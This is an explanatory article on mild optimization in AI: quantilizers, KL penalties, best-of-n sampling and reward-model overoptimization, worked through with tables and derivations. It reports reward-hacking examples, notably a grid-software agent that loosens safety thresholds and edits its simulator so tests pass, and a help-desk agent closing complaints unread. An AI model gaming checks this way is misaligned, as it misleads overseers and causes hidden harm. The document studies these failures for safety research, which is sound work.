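# How useful mildly optimizing AI agents can be, and what their mildness costs

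## What a mildly optimizing agent is and what holds it back

A mildly optimizing AI agent pursues its objective only to a limited degree instead of seeking the highest possible score. An agent here is any system that chooses among actions or outputs, such as one that trades shares or writes answers. *Mild optimization*, an entry on Arbital, a site about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), gives the example of a powerful system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer stops once it has painted the car, while a maximizer keeps going because some further step can always raise the probability that at least one car is pink, say from 0.999 to 0.9999, and nothing in the objective rules out extreme steps.

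Two designs make the idea precise: quantilizers, which come from theory, and KL-regularized policies, which come from the everyday training of language models. Both start from a trusted distribution of behaviour, called the base distribution, and limit how far the agent can depart from it. This limits both the harm a flawed objective can do and what the agent can achieve.

### Why the highest score can be the wrong target

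Nobody can write down everything they want from an agent, so developers use a proxy reward, a score that only approximates what people want, such as the number of tests a program passes or the output of a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward is correlated with real quality early in training, but this correlation breaks down when strong optimization pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

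*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, classifies this as "extremal Goodhart", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Weak optimization may give no warning of the problem, because the proxy and the goal can agree over the whole range that a weak optimizer reaches and diverge just beyond it.

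*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Then it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a serious blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random could hardly get a code change accepted and so would do little damage here.

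A developer can patch any of these loopholes after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to find in advance. They also prove that a proxy safe enough for a fully capable maximizer would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of another. An extension allows similar outcomes to be clustered, but makes the same assumption about the clusters. Human preferences are more regular than that, so the theorem points to a risk but doesn't establish how much information a safe proxy would need in practice.

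Also, not every proxy fails when an agent optimizes it hard. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often very large values occur in the true goal and in the proxy's error. If they are more common in the goal, harder selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common than extreme goal values, harder selection first stops helping and then does harm. Developers seldom know in advance which case applies.

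### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. It requires a proxy reward and a base distribution, which might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. For a language model, the base distribution is the reference model, usually the model before training on the reward.

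A q-quantilizer ranks the base distribution's actions by proxy reward, discards all but the best fraction q, and picks at random from the rest in proportion to their base probabilities. The fraction is a share of probability, not a count of actions, so an action that people take often fills more of it than one they take rarely. Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that q = 1 is plain imitation of the base distribution, and that the agent turns into a maximizer as q approaches zero.

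The random draw matters because it limits a quantilizer's probability of taking any one action to a fixed multiple of that action's base probability. A satisficer, which also seems mild because it accepts any option above some threshold, has no such limit. Arbital notes that the most extreme option also clears the threshold, and that building a maximizer to do the job may clear it too.

Taylor's safety result limits the harm that the proxy reward misses. A q-quantilizer's expected harm of this kind is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. In *New paper*, MIRI's summary of the work, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Among all rules that respect the same cap, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward.

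The guarantee limits a quantilizer's expected cost to a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so its usefulness depends on how safe the base distribution is. If actions drawn from that distribution almost never do serious harm, a factor of 100 may be tolerable. But if one in a hundred is disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose a disastrous action every time and still satisfy the bound. Someone with a trustworthy estimate of the base distribution's expected cost can work back from it to a value of q.

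The guarantee also requires that the unmeasured effects are never beneficial. Carey shows that if they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, the guarantee disappears for every q below 1. Large benefits might then offset large harms, so that the average looks harmless, and selection could keep the harms while dropping the benefits. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

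*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, treats the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a practical design. Best-of-n sampling is a similar but practical method that draws n outputs from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 10 it behaves much like a 0.1-quantilizer, and it can make no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

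### KL divergence and the KL-regularized policy

For language models, developers commonly use a penalty instead of a cutoff. The penalty needs a measure of how far a new policy π (the rule that gives each output its probability) has moved from the base distribution π₀. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

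The sum runs over all outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a quantilizer's cutoff falls exactly between two actions, its divergence is log(1/q), so each halving of q adds one bit.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens without a penalty. A policy that maximizes expected reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several if they tie. This would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. The standard remedy is to maximize

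E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the proxy reward and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much extra reward the policy must earn to justify a given departure. The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula by inserting π* into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. Control theorists had the same exponential form in the 2000s, and according to Dymetman, people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

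The policy multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If one output scores β points more than another, its odds relative to the other are e (about 2.72) times what they were under the base distribution. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the base distribution as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Training only approximates the formula. Developers can also impose a divergence budget, a fixed upper limit on total KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at such a limit.

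### Ten actions, worked through

Suppose an agent runs a help desk and its proxy reward is the number of complaints it closes in an hour. It has ten possible actions, and the base distribution is how often the human staff take each one. Actions 1 to 9 are honest ways of working, and their proxy reward equals their true value. Action 10 is closing complaints unread. Its proxy reward is 10, but it does a hidden harm of 40, so its true value is −30. The staff take this action one time in a hundred.

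| Action (= proxy reward) | Base distribution | 0.1-quantilizer | KL-regularized, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 15% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 15% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 0 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 10% | 0 | 4.9% |
| 7 | 10% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 8 | 6% | 60% | 21.9% |
| 9 | 3% | 30% | 29.7% |
| 10 (harmful) | 1% | 10% | 27.0% |

Actions 8, 9 and 10 together hold the top 10% of base probability, so the quantilizer makes each of them ten times as likely and gives every other action zero probability. The KL-regularized policy multiplies each action's base probability by e raised to its reward, then divides by the sum of these products. For action 10, the product is 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, and the sum over all ten actions is about 817, so its probability is 220/817, or about 27%. The same calculations apply to other settings.

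| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Chance of action 10 | Expected true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 4.00 | 1% | 3.60 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 6.10 | 2% | 5.30 | 0.69 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 8.50 | 10% | 4.50 | 2.30 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10.00 | 100% | −30.00 | 4.61 |
| Best of 10 samples | 7.94 | 9.6% | 4.11 | 1.38 |
| KL-regularized, β = 5 | 5.28 | 2.9% | 4.11 | 0.13 |
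| KL-regularized, β = 2 | 6.99 | 9.2% | 3.31 | 0.71 |
| KL-regularized, β = 1 | 8.49 | 27.0% | −2.29 | 1.79 |

As selection tightens, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true value rises for a while and then falls. Researchers call this later stage overoptimization, and experiments on language models have reproduced it. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version called "Goldilocks' Law": an agent that would cause a catastrophe at full strength can beat an uninformed baseline if a KL penalty holds it back by the right amount. The theorem shows that a suitable strength exists for some proxy reward, but it doesn't provide a way to find that strength for the proxy a developer has.

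The 0.1-quantilizer and the KL-regularized policy with β = 1 earn almost the same proxy reward, about 8.5. The KL-regularized policy has a lower KL divergence, 1.79 nats against 2.30, but takes the harmful action nearly three times as often. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay modest even when one rare action becomes 27 times as likely. The quantilizer caps that ratio for each action separately. This example is a hard case for both designs because the harmful action ranks highest, where selection raises an action's probability the most. If action 4 had been the harmful one, the 0.1-quantilizer would never have taken it.

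### Which way the settings run

A small q and a small β both mean stronger optimization, so the safe settings are a large q and a large β. This is easy to get backwards, partly because "a strong KL penalty" sounds like strong optimization. β sets the penalty for leaving the base distribution, so a large β keeps the agent close to it. Other common settings run in the opposite direction. A larger n in best-of-n sampling means stronger selection, and a larger divergence budget lets the agent move further from the base distribution. Marklund and colleagues write the trade-off with a parameter λ that multiplies the reward. Their λ corresponds to 1/β, so a large λ is dangerous.

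The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, β must be ten times larger too for the policy to stay the same. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the rewards, so its q does not need to change.

Whatever the notation, someone has to choose the quantilizer's setting. *Embedded Agency* describes it as a knob that appears to improve performance as it is turned up, while the risk grows until a failure that may come suddenly. In the help-desk example, a manager who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise from 4.00 to 6.10, 8.50 and then 10.00, and would have no reason to stop.

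### The price of holding back

Alignment tax is the usual name for the performance, compute or time that developers give up to make a system safer. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to a maximal tax, where the safe version is useless.

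Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the expense of development and from delay before release, and measures lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a safer model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to match a rival model's performance, it needs twice as much computation whenever it is used, a tax of 100%.

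A mild optimizer's tax is hard to judge from its proxy reward. The 0.5-quantilizer at the help desk scores 6.10 where a maximizer scores 10, an apparent loss of 3.90. Given the hidden cost, accepting that loss is the best trade in the table. If action 10 had instead been an excellent new way of handling complaints, the same 3.90 would have been a real sacrifice. The proxy reward is the same in both cases, which is why the developer wanted a mild optimizer.

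The restraint mainly limits brilliant and rare actions. An action with a base probability of one in a million has at most one chance in ten thousand under a 0.01-quantilizer, however good it is, and an action with a base probability of zero stays at zero under every policy described here. Arbital raises the same worry about the long run, noting that if good outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them. Much of the hope for advanced AI rests on results that people would rarely or never reach by themselves, which raises the question of whether an agent that only reweights what its base distribution would plausibly do can produce results worth having.

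## How much a given setting can achieve

Suppose the base distribution produces a plan for an effective new drug only once in a million attempts. The agent's setting limits how likely this plan can become. A quantilizer can make the plan at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and only if the proxy reward ranks it in the top fraction q. A divergence budget can allow a much larger increase in the plan's probability.

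### Raising a one-in-a-million outcome

Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, work out how likely an event can become when a distribution can shift only by a limited amount. They study classifiers that must handle distorted data, but the mathematics also applies to agents.

They show that the answer depends only on the event's base probability p. Take any policy within the budget and look at the ratio of new to old probability for each outcome. Replace the ratios inside the event by their average, and do the same outside it. The event keeps its total probability, and the divergence can't rise, because averaging never increases a convex function. So the policy that favours the event most multiplies everything inside it by one number and everything outside it by another. With a budget of B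 nats, the highest probability s that the event can reach solves

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) = B

For p = one in a million and B = 10 nats, s is about 76%. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. It multiplies probabilities by at most 22,026, so the plan's probability reaches about 2.2%.

| Base probability | KL budget of 1 nat | Quantilizer, q = 0.37 (1 nat) | KL budget of 10 nats | Quantilizer, q = 0.000045 (10 nats) |
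|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.27% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 1 in 370,000 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 1 in 370 million | 52% | 1 in 45,000 |

A KL limit and a quantilizer can both make an event of base probability p certain once the divergence reaches ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that below that point, a KL limit of B nats can raise the probability of a very rare event to approximately B/ln(1/p), so each extra nat adds a roughly constant amount. Under a quantilizer, each extra nat multiplies the attainable probability by 2.72. Compared with a one-in-a-million plan, a plan a thousand times rarer has an attainable probability about a third lower under the 10-nat KL limit and 99.9% lower under the quantilizer.

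The equation also gives the base probability of the rarest plan that a setting can raise to a 50% chance. At 10 nats, this is about one in two billion under the KL budget and one in 44,000 under the quantilizer. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) derives a cruder lower bound, showing that for a budget of B ≥ 1 nats, an event can reach probability s only if its base probability is at least exp(−3B/s). Either way, the range of plans within reach grows exponentially with the budget.

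These budgets cover a whole task. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) notes that the divergence over a language model's lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A budget of ten nats over a thousand steps therefore allows an average of only 0.01 nats per step. The effects of quantilizing at each step also accumulate. An agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 2²⁰, or slightly more than a million.

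### Why a limit on the average allows more

The quantilizer's log-ratio is 10 for everything it might do. The KL-limited policy that reaches 76% has a log-ratio of about 13.5 when it carries out the plan, which means the plan has become 763,000 times as likely as before. When the policy does anything else, its log-ratio is about −1.4, which partly offsets the plan's high log-ratio. Weighted by how often each happens, the two average 10.

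Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, found the same difference when trying to stop generative models from reproducing copyrighted work. They compare a model with a "safe" one that wasn't trained on the work. If no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model, then no set of outputs is either, so copying stays improbable. With a KL limit of k bits, they get a similar result only by assuming that the log-ratio is rarely far from its mean. A quantilizer meets that assumption perfectly, but the policy in the drug example doesn't, because its log-ratio is either 13.5 or −1.4.

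There are limits of intermediate strictness. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared ratio, so it penalizes a large ratio on a rare event much more heavily than KL does. The formula that Aigner-Horev and colleagues give for it makes a three-way comparison possible, in which each budget equals the divergence of a quantilizer with setting q:

| Limit | Approximate highest probability of a rare event | One in a million, q = e⁻¹⁰ |
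|---|---|---|
| Cap on every ratio | p/q | 2.2% |
| Chi-squared budget | √(p/q) | 15% |
| KL budget | ln(1/q)/ln(1/p) | 72% (exactly: 76%) |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) recommends limits based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes a close relative of the chi-squared divergence, because a KL penalty may not grow in proportion when a policy moves probability onto extreme rewards. It proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward bounded if extreme rewards are rare enough in the base distribution.

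The equation is the same for good and bad events, so a KL budget that can raise the probability of a rare good plan to 76% can also raise that of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to 76%.

### The useful plan and the catastrophe

Let u be the base probability of a useful plan and c that of a catastrophe. To give the plan a probability of s, a quantilizer needs a q of at most u/s. At q = u/s, the catastrophe's probability can be as high as sc/u. For a given s, this bound depends only on the ratio u/c, and no choice of q can lower it. The table uses the largest q that can bring the plan to 50%, and gives the highest probability the catastrophe could have at that q if the proxy reward ranked it first.

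| Useful plan | Catastrophe | Ratio u/c | q needed | Catastrophe, quantilizer | Catastrophe, KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 10 million | 0.02 | 1 in 20 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 100,000 | 0.0002 | 1 in 200,000 | 21% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 0.000002 | 1 in 2,000 | 33% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.000002 | 50% | 50% |
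| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.000000002 | 100% | 74% |

In the top rows, a quantilizer is both useful and safe. It works well on a task where competent people succeed one time in a hundred and cause a disaster one time in a billion. In the third row, a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe may already be too high for an agent that acts thousands of times. In the last two rows, mildness gives no useful protection, because any setting loose enough to allow the plan also allows the catastrophe.

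The results in the KL column are bad throughout, but they describe a worst case in which the proxy reward singles out the catastrophe. If the proxy reward scores the plan and the catastrophe equally, a KL-regularized policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at u/c. If the catastrophe scores higher, the ratio falls. When u/c is 1,000, the catastrophe needs to score only 6.9β more than the plan to become equally likely (ln 1,000 = 6.9). A quantilizer's probabilities don't depend on score differences among the actions above its cutoff.

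Developers can also improve the ratio by changing the task. An agent that has to make one paperclip, with metal and tools at hand and no extra reward for a second, has many safe plans that earn the full reward, and each of them adds to u.

The hard part is knowing c. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a billion actions, someone would have to sample about three billion actions and never see it. For rare catastrophes, then, c has to come from an argument about the base distribution, such as the claim that the people it imitates would never do a certain thing.

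### When to imitate, quantilize or maximize

Ryan Carey's "robust reward problem" (*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, 2019) replaces an estimate of the catastrophe's probability with a weaker assumption. It splits the true value of an action into the proxy reward U and a hidden reward I. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the designer knows only that I averages at least −k over them. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but shouldn't keep making the same mistake when demonstrating the task.

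Carey then judges each strategy by the worst hidden reward that fits this knowledge. The best strategy depends on what else the designer can assume.

| Hidden effects of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, no benefit | Quantilization | Average U of the top fraction q, minus k/q |
| Harm of at most c, unlimited benefit | Maximization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest U minus c, or average U minus k |
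| Unlimited harm, unlimited benefit | Imitation | Average U minus k |

At the help desk, the staff caused a hidden harm of 40 one time in a hundred, so k is 0.4. For q = 0.5 the guarantee is 6.10 − 0.4/0.5 = 5.30, which equals the true value in the earlier table. The two are equal because all the hidden harm came from the top-ranked action, which is the worst case.

If no action at the help desk could do more than 5 points of hidden harm, a maximizer would guarantee 10 − 5 = 5, against 3.6 for imitation, so holding back would be a mistake. If the harm could reach 40, the maximizer's guarantee would fall to −30 and imitation would be better. No policy between imitation and maximizing guarantees more than the better of the two.

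*When to use quantilization* places fully general, autonomous tasks in the last row, because an agent's actions in them can have hugely good or hugely bad consequences. Only imitation remains for those tasks, and it can make work faster but not better than that of the people imitated. For narrower tasks, the post sets several conditions for using quantilization. A modest improvement of around 1/q over a human has to be enough, people have to express everything important in either the reward or the demonstrations, and the agent must not make large unseen benefits rarer. The proxy reward must also rise steeply enough to justify departing from imitation. The post leaves open whether any important task meets all these conditions.

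A discussion under the same post applies this to hiring a teacher by test scores. Picking at random from teachers who score above some threshold works if only a fixed amount of the measured performance is fake. But if all the teachers exploit the tests as far as they can, nothing limits the fakery, and the guarantee fails.

Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. In one, a one-legged robot earned its proxy reward for leaning forward and its true reward for hopping along. A maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true reward penalized. In the third, a car earned its proxy reward for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach a finishing line.

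The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. The robot also did substantially better than plain imitation at q = 0.01, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. In theory, pinball was the most favourable task for quantilizers, since its hidden effects could only be harmful and the guarantee applied.

Lack of data may explain some of this, because a small q also leaves an imitator with little to learn from. Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring demonstrations, and 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 runs for the robot.

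### The best q when rewards follow a bell curve

A quantilizer's guarantee is the average proxy reward of the actions it accepts, minus an allowance for hidden harm, k/q. Lowering q raises both the average and the allowance. The quantilizer should widen its selection as long as the next action in the ranking has a higher proxy reward than the current guarantee. At the best q, the guarantee therefore equals the proxy reward of the lowest-ranked action the quantilizer accepts.

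Suppose that proxy rewards in the base distribution follow a normal distribution, and measure everything in standard deviations from its mean:

| Average hidden harm k | Best q | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

A guarantee of 1.9 standard deviations is a real gain, because it means the agent's average result is at least as good as an action that beats 97% of the base distribution's actions. But raising the guarantee from 1.9 to 4.4 takes a base distribution that does ten thousand times less hidden harm. This is partly because very high rewards are so rare in a normal distribution. If excellent plans were more common, a small q would achieve more.

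When k is uncertain, it is safer to set q too high than too low. Suppose k is really 0.001 but a cautious designer assumes 0.01 and chooses q = 0.026. The guarantee is then 2.3 instead of 2.7. If the designer instead assumes 0.001 when k is really 0.01, and chooses q = 0.0033, the allowance for hidden harm is about 3.0. This cancels the whole average proxy reward, so the agent's guarantee is no better than it would be with imitation.

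For some proxies, no value of q works. If every high-scoring action is also very harmful, a small q selects harmful actions and a large q selects little besides ordinary behaviour, so the designer needs a different proxy. Accepting every action that scores within, say, 10% of the maximum isn't a good substitute for q, because although this rule avoids mediocre actions, it is more likely to leave only harmful ones.

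### Setting q from a measured error

All this assumes that somebody knows k. The unsolved problems of quantilization listed in *Embedded Agency* include estimating the base distribution's expected error and choosing an acceptable level of risk. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns about its environment.

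In a 2023 LessWrong post on quantilization, Jeremy Gillen proposes deriving q from how well the proxy predicts true value. The developer first trains a model of true value on human-labelled examples. The model gives a range of plausible values for each action rather than a single score. The developer then estimates the model's average error on new labelled examples drawn from the base distribution. Statisticians call an upper limit on this error a generalization bound.

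With a quantilizer's cap, this average error can grow by at most a factor of 1/q. The developer can then work out the lowest true value each policy could have given the measured error, and choose the policy with the highest such value. In Gillen's toy example with 40 possible policies, q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about true value improved.

When the bound limits the average distance between the proxy reward and the true value, the best policy is always a quantilizer, and the table above applies with that distance in place of k. An average distance of 0.01 standard deviations gives q = 0.026. This bound also avoids the problem that unlimited benefits cause in Carey's analysis, because distances are never negative, so large benefits can't cancel large harms in the average. With other kinds of bound, the best policy sometimes also rejects the very top of the ranking, where the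 value estimates are most uncertain.

Generalization bounds tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that puts the error of a handwritten-digit classifier at no more than about 16%, when the estimated true error is 1.8%. In the bell-curve example, a ninefold overestimate like this would lower what the agent achieves by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is tolerable.

A more serious weakness is that the bound holds only for the kinds of action that people sampled and labelled, so a catastrophe that never appeared in the sample doesn't count towards the average. People must also be able to judge the outcomes. Gillen adds that strong optimization would require very accurate knowledge of human values, and that until that knowledge is available, the method will limit what an agent can do in a way that developers will be tempted to bypass.

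### A quantilizer as a maximizer with a few bits of output

In 2021 the LessWrong contributor itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that may output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. That is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million.

Half of the argument shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the best strategy with an n-bit description. If random strategies come from random strings of bits, any strategy with an n-bit description makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of them. A quantilizer with a q of about 2⁻ⁿ therefore draws only from strategies at least as good as the best n-bit one.

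The other half uses a fixed pseudo-random generator to produce a long numbered list of strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of these strategies belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction, so one should appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. The maximizer only has to output that strategy's number, which takes about n bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure as well.

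The argument uses random strategies as its base distribution, and a reply to the post pointed out that the result depends heavily on this choice. A robot that sends random commands to its motors will almost always twitch, so a quantilizer would need an astronomically small q to make a cup of coffee. If people instead steer the robot by joystick and succeed about half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer over their behaviour will do better than they do. It corresponds to a maximizer with only 2 bits of output, which it uses to choose among the things a person might have done.

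The equivalence therefore still holds, but it doesn't show that quantilizers are useless, because what each bit achieves depends on the base distribution. If the base distribution is random typing, 20 bits are enough to determine about four letters, but if it is a competent chemist's drafts, 20 bits are enough to pick roughly the best of a million.

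## What a unit of divergence buys in reward

A limit on divergence also limits how much proxy reward an agent can gain over its base distribution. If extreme rewards are rare, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so each extra nat adds less than the one before. True value rises even less once overoptimization begins.

### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

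Rank the base distribution's outputs by proxy reward and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n outputs has a percentile below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The density under the base distribution is 1, which makes nuⁿ⁻¹ the ratio of new to old probability as well. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the KL divergence:

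KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm of the new density is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u under that density is −1/n. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that each output occupies a single point on the percentile scale, but an output with base probability p covers a stretch of length p. Best-of-n sampling can't favour the top of that stretch over the bottom, because both are the same output, so the real divergence is lower than the formula gives.

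The paper's simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n sampling returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and grows without limit.

The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates. This usually holds for long answers but fails for short factual ones. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on prompts such as one asking for the capital of France, the formula's value was already too high at about 20 samples. Studies that rely on it therefore overstate how far best-of-n sampling moves from the base distribution.

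### The square-root ceiling

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a limit that applies to every method. Suppose the proxy reward is "sub-Gaussian" under the base distribution, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then no policy can raise the expected reward by more than

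σ√(2 KL)

The limit follows from the formula for the KL-regularized policy. For any policy, expected reward minus β KL is at most β ln Z. If rewards are sub-Gaussian, β ln Z is at most the base distribution's average reward plus σ²/(2β). So any policy's gain over that average is at most β KL + σ²/(2β), for every β > 0. This bound is smallest at β = σ/√(2 KL), where it equals the limit, σ√(2 KL).

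If rewards are exactly normal, a KL-regularized policy reaches the ceiling. It moves the whole bell curve up by σ²/β without changing its width, and its divergence is σ²/(2β²). Halving β therefore doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. Best-of-n sampling comes close to the same ceiling:

| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Gain (standard deviations) | Ceiling for that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
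| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

Best-of-1,000 sampling gets 94% of the largest reward gain possible with 5.91 nats of divergence. A quantilizer with the same divergence gains 3.08 standard deviations of reward.

Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on how rewards are distributed under the base distribution. A base distribution with a wider spread of rewards or a heavier upper tail can raise it. For a class of moderately heavy tails called sub-gamma, the ceiling becomes σ√(2 KL) + c KL, where c measures how heavy the tail is. The extra term grows in proportion to the divergence, so returns diminish much less.

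When rewards are exponentially distributed, best-of-1,000 sampling gains 6.49 standard deviations for the same 5.91 nats of divergence, twice as much as when they are normally distributed. As before, the heavier tail helps only if it comes from real quality and not from the proxy's errors.

### Measuring the peak in true reward

The ceiling limits the proxy reward, but it can't be used to work out how much of the gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured that in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model (a network that scores answers) with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model.

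The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000 or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. They recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

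The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the change in gold score follows

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each method and proxy. They settled on the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, where it has an infinite slope.

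Both laws imply that a developer who optimizes too far can lose all the reward gained. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since d is the square root of the divergence, the gain disappears at four times the divergence that maximizes it. With reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at that peak.

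Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for noise. This lowers a, flattening the curve, but the true score never falls. When the noise and the true score have equal variance, best-of-1,000 sampling raises the true score by 2.29 standard deviations, compared with 3.24 without noise. The constant b mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, as when a proxy still gives longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

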